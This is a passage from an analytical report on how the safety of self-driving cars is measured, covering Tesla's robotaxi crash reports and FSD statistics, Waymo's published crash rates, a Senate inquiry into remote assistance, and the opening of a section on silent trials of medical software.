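The evidence that monitored rides had ended in Austin came from outside Tesla. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported the change on 20 August, based on public information that included Robotaxi Tracker, a website that collects rides logged automatically by its users' apps. The site's creator, Ethan McKanna, said that all 170 rides logged over two weeks, in 54 cars, had run without a monitor. If these rides were a random sample, the rule of three would imply that at most about 2% of rides still had one, but the sample includes only rides that the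 site's users happened to take.

McKanna, who produced the main independent count, had spent that summer as an intern on Tesla's robotaxi team. This tie to the company doesn't make his data wrong, and riders' posts online supported his conclusion. Part of the apparent jump came from better data. A week earlier, the site had shown only 28 active unsupervised cars in six markets. After revising his sources, McKanna found nearly twice as many in Austin alone.

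On 3 September, Tesla put its first Cybercabs into service in Austin. These cars have no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger cannot take over. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla announced the same day that its robotaxis had driven more than one million miles without a monitor, up from 380,000 in late July. The Texas Tribune cited Robotaxi Tracker's count of more than 200 unsupervised cars in Texas and Florida. A month later, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) estimated that there were 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. The two counts may cover different cars, but outsiders cannot reconcile them without Tesla's own figures.

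A car with no supervisor on board may still have a remote one. In August a rider filmed a robotaxi creeping forward, reversing, and driving through a row of plastic posts that had stood there since at least February 2024. The Next Web noted that nobody outside Tesla knew whether a remote operator had approved the manoeuvre, or how many cars each operator covers.

### The federal crash-reporting order

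The main official record of these cars' crashes comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025). The order requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads if the driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. The requirements are stricter for automated driving systems, including those in the robotaxis, than for driver-assistance systems such as FSD in customers' cars.

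| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Within five days | Within five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | By the middle of the next month, if the damage exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

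A company must report an alleged crash once it learns of it, even if it has not verified the details, and must update its report of a serious crash if it later learns something materially different. Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla initially filed one robotaxi crash as "property damage only". NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 a day for each violation. The Texas Tribune reports that the agency is investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly, so the record may be incomplete.

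NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report their fleet size or mileage, a limitation the agency acknowledges on its data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to start collecting mileage. It explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. It also declined to require reports of near misses, which would burden companies, or independent verification, which would delay the reports.

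This reasoning suits an agency that looks for defects, since a single crash can reveal one. But whether Tesla was right to remove its monitors depends on the crash rate, which can't be calculated without knowing how many miles the cars drove.

Outsiders therefore had to estimate the mileage. In February 2026 the news site Electrek divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 reported crashes and got one crash every 57,000 miles. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reported this as nearly four times the human rate. The comparison was weak because the 14 crashes included minor contacts that human drivers often don't report. At the time, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell how many of the 14 were minor, because Tesla had withheld the crash descriptions.

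### Why Tesla kept the descriptions secret

The order lets companies claim confidentiality only for the software version, whether the car was within its approved operating conditions, and the narrative (a short description of the crash). Tesla withheld every robotaxi narrative. Competitors including Waymo, Zoox and May Mobility published detailed ones, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla argued that publication would cause it "financial harm" because rivals could use the information to assess its progress.

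Tesla made this argument more fully in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter about eight crashes on which NHTSA had separately requested data. It wrote that the material would reveal what its software can do, what data its cars record and transmit, and how it investigates incidents. These are plausible reasons to protect engineering files, but they apply much less to the robotaxi narratives, which mostly cover where the car was, how fast it was going and what it hit.

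NHTSA tells companies to mark only the words that need protection. But once a company files a proper claim, the agency keeps the marked text confidential until its chief counsel rules on the claim. A company can therefore keep a whole narrative secret for months by marking all of it confidential.

In May 2026, Tesla refiled the 17 reports without the confidentiality claims, but it still disclosed less about its customers' cars. In June, senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA to ask why it let Tesla redact the details of crashes involving FSD (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) still relied on redacted federal records.

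### What the 17 narratives showed

The crashes happened between July 2025 and March 2026, all with a human monitor in the car. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's descriptions of them, which fall into four groups.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the robotaxi | 8 |
| The robotaxi hit a fixed or parked object while the software was driving | 6 |
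| A dog ran into the robotaxi's path | 1 |
| A remote driver hit an object | 2 |

In six of the first eight crashes, the robotaxi was standing still, usually at a red light or a stop sign. While the software was driving, robotaxis hit six objects: two kerbs, a metal chain, an electrical pole, a parked tow truck and a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street. One of the kerb strikes followed a puncture. Two of the 17 crashes caused minor injuries.

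Electrek concluded that most of the crashes "were not the fault of the autonomous system". That is right if the crashes involving the two remote drivers and the dog are not blamed on the software. Other people or animals caused nine of the 17 crashes, a bare majority. The reporting rules make Tesla look slightly worse in this count, however. Tesla must report a robotaxi scraping a pole even if the damage is trivial, but it has to report another car tapping a stationary robotaxi only if someone goes to hospital or the damage is more substantial.

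The crash narratives do not cover collisions that the monitors prevented. If the monitors prevented half of the collisions with objects that the software would have caused, the software alone would have hit 12 objects instead of six. If they prevented 80%, it would have hit 30. Tesla has not published how many times the monitors intervened, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is more accurate.

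In both remote-driving crashes, the monitor had asked for help, and a second human supervisor, the remote driver, then crashed the car. In July 2025 the software failed to move the car forward, and the remote driver drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote driver hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. In response to a Senate inquiry, Tesla had said that it limits remote driving to under 10 mph and uses it to move cars out of awkward positions without waiting for someone to reach them.

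### Crashes after the monitors left

Tesla has continued to publish narratives. In two of the next four reports, another vehicle reversed into the robotaxi, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. In another, a robotaxi in Dallas turned into a parking lot and hit a thin metal chain, much as one in Austin had done eight months earlier. In the fourth, a remote driver drove a robotaxi into a hidden tree stump in Houston at 2 mph.

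In the narrative of one of these reports, Tesla wrote that its car had stopped before an SUV reversed into it, but on the form it listed the car's movement as "Backing." An investigator could use video to determine which statement is correct, but the public has only the two statements.

*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, reports that the federal data listed 43 robotaxi crashes by late November, 24 of them involving cars without a monitor. The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, over nearly two million miles in total.

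In July, Elluswamy claimed "zero notable incidents" after six driverless crashes in May and June alone. Tesla could reasonably leave out a 2 mph collision with a tree stump, but it has not said what makes an incident notable.

Motorhead concludes that robotaxi crashes have grown faster than mileage, but Tesla's announced mileage suggests the opposite for the driverless cars. Those cars had nine crashes by the end of July, when Tesla had announced about 380,000 miles, or one every 42,000 miles. In August and September they had 15 crashes over roughly 1.6 million miles, or one every 107,000. The improvement could be real, but it is based on few crashes and on mileage totals that only Tesla can verify. Tesla also does not publish miles by road type, so the improvement could reflect a move to easier streets.

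Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote driver was in control. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it did not list a remote operator on the form. Someone reading only the coded fields would have blamed the software for a human's mistake, which is a good reason to publish the narratives. Even with the narratives, outsiders cannot calculate the risk of remote driving, because Tesla does not disclose how often remote operators drive its cars.

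The latest crash reports also mix driverless service with supervised testing. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counts eight Cybercab crashes in the two months after the launch. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four happened in driverless service, all at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries were during high-speed tests with a test driver. In one of September's more serious reports, a Model Y robotaxi drove over a pothole in Dallas at 29 mph, and a rider alleged that they had sought medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*.

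### Tesla's safety statistics for supervised driving

Tesla's best-known safety figures come from customers who use FSD (Supervised), which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires the driver to watch the road. In July 2025, a month after the Austin launch, the company's finance chief said a car using it was ten times safer. In November Musk claimed 85% fewer crashes in a chart he showed shareholders. He used the figures to justify less supervision, saying Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then, within a month or two, let drivers text at the wheel. By May 2026 Tesla had not allowed texting.

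Tesla counts a collision as "major" when an airbag or similar single-use restraint deploys. To estimate how often American drivers in general have major collisions, Tesla divides total U.S. vehicle mileage by the estimated number of vehicles involved in police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed.

Many crashes that require a tow truck are too mild to set off an airbag, so the national figure includes crashes that Tesla would not count for its own cars. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the calculation for Reuters using only airbag crashes for both Tesla and the national figure. Tesla's advantage fell from ten times to about three. Tesla says the towing data match its major collisions better than the alternatives, one of which consists mostly of crashes with only property damage and another only of fatal crashes. That explains its choice of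 database, but not why it did not select the airbag crashes that the same database records.

The benchmark also covers much older cars. Teslas are 4.1 years old on average, compared with 12.8 years for all American vehicles. Newer cars of most makes have features such as automatic emergency braking, so part of the difference that Tesla attributes to FSD comes from driving a newer car.

Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, whereas NHTSA uses 30 seconds. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, reports in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla says its window allows for the time drivers need to notice a hazard and take over. He replies that drivers can take much longer when danger surprises them. NHTSA says its longer window allows for the handover and for confusion over who is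 driving. A 30-second window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the software, so Tesla could publish the figure for both windows to show how much the choice matters.

Tesla's data may omit some crashes. Its cars report collisions automatically, but a violent crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data. Tesla acknowledges that damage and poor mobile coverage can cause gaps. The police data on other drivers do not depend on such equipment, so the gaps make FSD look safer by comparison.

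While other flaws favour Tesla, unreported crashes make human drivers look safer than they are. Tesla cites a federal estimate that police are not told about 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. The effect is probably smaller for crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

Tesla did not answer Reuters' questions, but its report addresses most of these objections. Tesla calls the comparison with manually driven Teslas "the most direct and statistically valid", because all the cars belong to the same fleet and report crashes in the same way. That comparison avoids the mismatch between airbags and tow trucks and much of the difference in age, but it also gives a much smaller advantage. Koopman took these figures, which are apparently for highways, from Tesla's November 2025 report.

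| Driving | Miles per major collision | Advantage of FSD |
|---|---|---|
| FSD (Supervised) | 8.9 million | |
| Manually driven Teslas with active safety features | 5 million | 1.8 times |
| Tesla's estimate for all American vehicles | 1.5 million | 5.9 times |

As a rough check, dividing 5.9 by the factor of three that Reuters found for the airbag error gives about two, which is close to Tesla's own 1.8. (The factor came from an earlier version of Tesla's figures, so the match may be partly luck.)

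An advantage of 1.8 times is also easier to overturn. It would disappear if a 30-second window and the missing telemetry added 78% to the crashes attributed to FSD. Nobody outside Tesla can check this, because the company does not publish the underlying crash data. Drivers also tend to avoid using FSD in difficult traffic, so some of the remaining advantage may come from easier roads. Koopman thinks a fair comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving.

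Even a sound figure would describe the software and a human supervisor together. By the catch-rate formula, the software alone would have a major collision every 1.8 million miles if drivers caught 80% of its errors, and every 445,000 miles if they caught 95%, compared with every 5 million miles for a person driving a Tesla manually. The published statistic could therefore be correct even if the software alone were far worse than a human driver.

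No American regulator has publicly tested Tesla's claims. NHTSA referred Reuters to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices misleading advertising. The commission declined to comment. Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet sizes and road types, along with the data and methods behind any public safety claim a company makes.

Tesla published more when it needed approval in Europe. In September 2026, a month before a European Union committee was due to vote on FSD (Supervised), Tesla released an evidence page, *Article 39*, claiming 4.1 times fewer crashes over 102 million kilometres of customers' driving in Europe (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*). The page explains its statistical methods and compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, which is close to the comparison Koopman had wanted Tesla to lead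 with in the United States.

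## Waymo: published crash rates and undisclosed remote help

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, which Tesla does not disclose, along with a list of its crashes and a comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Outside researchers using other methods have also found that its cars crash less often than people do. But Waymo does not disclose how often remote staff help its cars, and neither do the six other companies that Senator Markey asked in early 2026.

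### How Waymo counts crashes and miles

Waymo calls these miles "rider-only", meaning that nobody in the car or elsewhere is driving, although a remote assistant may give advice. Many of the cars are empty. The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too little for a statistical test.

The crash data come from reports that Waymo must file under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. Before comparing its crashes with those of human drivers, Waymo removes any in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked. This makes the comparison fairer, because police data on human drivers also leave out such vehicles. However, the figures would also omit a collision between two other cars that swerved to avoid a Waymo.

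Waymo then sorts the crashes into overlapping classes of severity, counting injuries to anyone involved and ignoring who was at fault.

| Outcome, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

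These rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A Waymo that hits a car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Police-recorded crashes in the US involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile nearly doubles Waymo's apparent risk.

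### The human benchmark

Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. It then weights the human crash rate by where its own cars drive. If people had six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and Waymo drove 75% of its miles downtown, the benchmark would be 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 crashes per million miles. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix.

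Human drivers also have crashes that are never reported to the police. The federal estimate is 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate for these crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit its cities. It does not adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are in those categories.

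### From 7 million miles to 271 million

Waymo's first large comparison covered 7.14 million miles through October 2023. In the first version, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles against 2.80 for human drivers, an 85% reduction. Later papers cite the journal version's 80%. When Waymo (2024) launched its public data hub, the total had passed 22 million miles. In a 2025 study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

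The reduction in injury crashes has since barely changed. Waymo reported 82% in its updates at 170 million, 220.6 million and 271.3 million miles, while the reduction in serious-injury crashes rose from 92% to 94% to 95%. These results are not independent, because each release includes all the earlier miles.

The published percentages imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024. Allowing for chance variation, the true reduction is between roughly 79% and 85%. That range does not include uncertainty about unreported human crashes, which Waymo says it has no straightforward way to calculate. In the most serious class, Waymo had about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo bases this class on police reports and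 marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Two more confirmed cases would lower the estimated reduction from 95% to 91%.

The advantage also varies by place and type of crash. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark in San Francisco and 65% fewer in Los Angeles. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 predicted from the benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 predicted. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

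### What outsiders can check

Anyone can download four data files from Waymo's hub. They list Waymo's miles in each city, the federal report number and severity of each crash, comparisons with human drivers, and the human and Waymo miles in each small map area. An outsider can therefore look up a crash in NHTSA's records and recalculate the rate if they disagree with how Waymo classified it. The release notes (Waymo, 2025) describe changes in method and link to older versions of the data. The hub does not break down mileage by software version or by whether the car had passengers.

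The most thorough outside test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of every company's self-driving crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. This let them compare Waymo's crashes with police records without estimating how many crashes people fail to report.

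They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but the researchers left seven of the 64 crashes out of the injury count because the severity of the injuries was unknown. If they had included all seven, the injury crash rate would have been about 72% lower.

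The two benchmarks differ most in San Francisco. Waymo's is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27, partly because they included Oakland and other surrounding areas and did not weight the rate towards the streets where Waymo drives. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though this is based on only five Waymo crashes. The reduction in all police-reportable crashes there was smaller, at 35%, and with 25 crashes the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. Waymo's crash rate in the city is therefore lower than either benchmark, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which one is used.

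*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) provides a second test, which doesn't require mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars from all companies with the mix among human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle ahead. These results cannot show how often driverless cars crash, but they fit Waymo's finding that its cars avoid intersection crashes especially well.

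Jang used a language model to read the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model correctly identified only seven of these. The companies' framing had apparently skewed its output, so Jang relied on the recorded contact points instead. Teoh and colleagues consider reading every description by hand unsustainable as fleets grow, but Jang's results suggest that automating the job could introduce a bias in the companies' favour.

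An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), compared rates of crashes of all severities in San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles and Uber's human drivers had 15.5, a negligible difference given that Waymo had driven less than a million miles. Cruise's driverless cars had about 60, so Waymo's good record is little evidence about any other company's cars.

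### The RAVE checklist

In January 2024, researchers from IIHS, universities, insurers and self-driving companies met to agree on how to carry out Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) studies. Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues published the resulting fifteen recommendations, which cover data quality, transparency and interpretation, in *RAVE checklist*. Lin and colleagues single out the recommendation that researchers match crash types and exposure measures on both sides of a comparison, and account for geography, road type and operating conditions.

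One recommendation is to report crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. If one company's cars drive 1 million miles per crash where human drivers average 750,000, and another's drive 500,000 where human drivers average 250,000, both companies' cars drive 250,000 more miles per crash than humans do. But the first company's crash rate is 25% below the human rate, while the second's is 50% below.

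Waymo has published an assessment of its own method against the checklist. The checklist helps critics find the weak step in a study, but following it does not verify the underlying data. Waymo's researchers helped write the checklist, as did two of the three IIHS researchers who later tested Waymo's record.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies. Waymo replies that journals have peer-reviewed its method and that others can reproduce the results from public data. The IIHS study is a better answer because its researchers classified the crashes themselves and built a different benchmark, but they still had to use Waymo's mileage. If Waymo overstated its miles by 10%, every rate in both analyses would be about 9% lower than the true rate. California now collects mileage from companies in commercial service. Publishing it would let outsiders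 compare it with Waymo's figures, though Waymo supplies that mileage too.

Insurance claims provide evidence that does not depend on police reports. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The reinsurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo, so it is not fully independent either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) uses Waymo's published mileage and federal crash counts to estimate what insuring autonomous cars should cost.

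Critics can also object to comparing Waymo with all human drivers, since that group includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo says this is the right comparison for measuring how its service changes the safety of existing traffic. Teoh and colleagues agree that this is a legitimate question, but they distinguish it from the question of how Waymo compares with how well a human could drive, and they warn that beating the average does not make a service "safe". The insurance study partly addresses the point about old cars, because Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers in recent models. Nobody has good enough mileage data to make a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers or with taxi drivers yet.

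Empty cars also complicate the injury comparison, because they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS study's 64 crashes were empty. Jang calculated that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury severity between driverless and human crashes. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle are also down by 82%. Empty cars may therefore make the reduction in injuries look larger than it is, but they cannot explain the reduction in crashes severe enough to set off an airbag.

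Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Waymo counts them as serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to test them separately. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, the study's 50 million Waymo miles would have produced about one, so having none could easily be luck. Over 271 million miles, the expected number is about six, and none or one would be hard to attribute to chance, so a separate count of fatal crashes on the hub would already be informative. Waymo also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are counterfactual and Waymo built the simulator, so they are weaker evidence than the road record.

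Waymo's total also combines years of different software, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo replies that researchers routinely group versions of a safety technology and that recent miles make up most of the total. Outsiders can partly check whether the total reflects recent performance by subtracting one data release from the next. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, Waymo added 51 million miles and about 27 injury crashes, or 0.53 per million miles, down from 0.71 before. The drop could be chance, but the latest quarter gives no sign that recent performance is worse than the total suggests. This method cannot isolate the effect of a particular update, and results from surface streets are weak evidence about safety on freeways.

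### Harm without a crash

Crash data leave out some of the trouble that driverless cars cause. *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (Yarin and Anand, 2026) describes a Waymo that held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer climbed into the car and moved it. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, also report that Waymo called 911 nearly 99 times in its first nine months in the city about passengers who had passed out or could not get out. A human driver might have dealt with some of these cases without an ambulance.

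Waymo's crash data include collisions in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo car, but not delays caused when a stopped car holds up an ambulance, because nothing touched the car. Human drivers also did more than drive, and police, paramedics and Waymo's remote staff now do some of that other work.

### The Senate inquiry into remote help

Remote assistance is hard to identify even in the federal crash data. Both Waymo and Cruise used it, but Waymo enters "none" as the operator type for its driverless cars, while Cruise entered "remote". The federal form does not distinguish between remote staff who advise a car and those who drive it. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to make that distinction and to require every company to report its mileage by month, place and type of supervision.

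On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines. All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often remote staff help their cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report his office published on 31 March.

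Some companies had replied that the figures were confidential, not comparable between companies, or irrelevant to how well the cars drive. Confidentiality is the weakest reason to withhold a simple rate per mile, which reveals little about how the software works. Comparability is a stronger reason, since companies define a request for help differently, but a common definition would fix that.

At most of these companies, remote staff only advise the car, for example by telling it whether a lane is closed, while Tesla's staff can also drive it. Bad advice is less dangerous if the software can recognise it, and every company told Markey that its software would reject such advice. Zoox wrote that its car "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk.

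The companies disclosed more about delays in communication. The Senate report gives these figures for a signal travelling one way, in milliseconds.

| Company | Average delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

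A car at 25 mph travels about 9 feet during a 250-millisecond delay and 18 feet during a 500-millisecond delay. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No comparable threshold exists for remote advice. A car that has stopped for advice can usually wait, and the extra 100 milliseconds of delay from overseas is small compared with the time a person needs to look at the video and decide. But if the scene changes while the person is deciding, even a prompt answer may be out of date.

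Half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas. They need a local driving licence but not an American one, which Markey's office considers a serious risk because traffic rules differ between countries. A licence is a crude measure of whether someone can interpret an American street. The companies could settle the question with better evidence, such as the error rates of assistants in each location, but the Senate report contains no such figures.

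### The school bus

One case contradicts the assurance that the software will reject bad advice. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, examined a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out while children were boarding. According to the Senate report, the board found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

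The human assistant gave a wrong answer, and the software acted on it. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a delay had made the information out of date, but its report does not establish either. Since the car hit nothing, the event does not count in Waymo's crash rates. A published help rate would not have shown the error either, because it would count requests the same way whether the answers were correct or dangerous.

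### What a help rate would and would not show

The strongest reason for Waymo to publish how often its cars ask for remote help is that its crash record reflects the software and the remote staff together. The record is good evidence that the combination has worked. If Waymo later assigns more cars to each assistant, or sets the software to request help less often, it will have removed some human supervision, and the earlier record will be weaker evidence about the new arrangement. Outsiders cannot currently see whether Waymo has made such a change.

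A help rate would also indicate what might happen when many cars need help at once. If 1,000 cars averaged 10 mph and each asked for a minute of help every 10 miles, they would make 1,000 requests an hour and keep about 17 people busy. If a power cut made them all ask at the same time, those 17 people would need about an hour to answer every request. Several companies told Markey that a car that cannot reach its assistant in time will typically pull over, but some may be unable to do so without help. In a letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. Waymo says an outside auditor found that its programme follows industry best practices.

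A help rate would not show which company has the safer cars. Software that requests confirmation when it is already right could have a higher rate than software that drives on when it should request help. The rate also depends on what counts as help, as Cruise showed by describing its own figures in two very different ways. A company could lower its rate by excluding requests that the car resolved before anyone answered, much as Apple cut its reported disengagements by changing the definition.

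The more serious danger is that a company might improve its published help rate by making its cars request help less often. Suppose a car meets 100 uncertain situations in 10,000 miles and would choose wrongly in 10 of them without help. If it requests help every time and the remote assistants give two wrong answers, it makes two mistakes, and its help rate is one request per 100 miles. Suppose the company then raises the threshold for requesting help, so the car makes only 40 requests, which include six of the 10 situations it would get wrong. If the assistants give one wrong answer, the car makes five mistakes, four by itself and one on bad advice, yet its published rate improves to one request per 250 miles. Waymo's remote assistants do not watch for trouble unprompted, so probably nobody would catch the four mistakes as they happened.

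Companies already have a reason to reduce requests for help, even if they keep the numbers secret, because assistants cost money. Publication would add pressure from investors and journalists. Readers could detect a rate kept low by withholding needed help only if the company published it alongside the events that too little help would cause, such as traffic violations, blocked roads and wrong turns into closed streets. The company would also have to state how often an assistant's answer changed the car's plan or turned out to be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced a bill with "robust reporting requirements" for remote assistance. If the bill required only the number of requests, a car that made five mistakes would look better than one that made two but asked for help more often.

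## Medical software: silent trials and staged prescription renewals

Medicine has a close equivalent of shadow mode, called a silent trial. The software runs on current patients' data while clinicians treat those patients without seeing its output, and researchers later compare that output with what happened. For example, a hospital might have a program score every inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and check months later how many of the patients who developed sepsis had received high scores beforehand.

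A silent trial can provide better evidence than a shadow-mode log because hospital records also show what happened to the patient, while the log shows mainly what the driver did. Researchers can therefore credit the software for detecting a problem that the doctor missed. This advantage shrinks when treatment changes the outcome. If a doctor suspects an infection and gives antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm. A silent trial also cannot show whether clinicians would act on the warnings or learn to ignore them.

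Unlike the public in the driving cases, a hospital that buys prediction software also holds the records it needs to test the product.

### What researchers publish about silent trials

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues, found 75 silent trials in papers published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported scores for how well the software separated patients with a condition from those without it. Far fewer explained how the researchers had checked the software's answers against the patients' actual condition. The review found no formal guidelines for running a silent trial.

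Several reporting guidelines cover related studies. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a checklist for research on prediction models, can apply to a silent trial. Researchers using it should say where readers can find the protocol and registration, or state that none exists. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small early studies in which clinicians do see the output. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI (2020) cover the protocols and reports of full clinical trials, respectively, and both documents should state the software version.

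Leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial in advance if it assigns patients to an intervention. A silent trial changes nobody's care, so researchers can usually run one without registering it. They can then choose the alarm threshold or the definition of the disease after seeing the results, and leave a poor result unpublished. A developer could prevent most of this by publishing the software version, threshold, outcome definition and end date before the trial starts.

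### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that scored inpatients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although little information about its accuracy was public. Epic's own documents reported a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the model would rank a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. On this standard measure, guessing would score 0.5.

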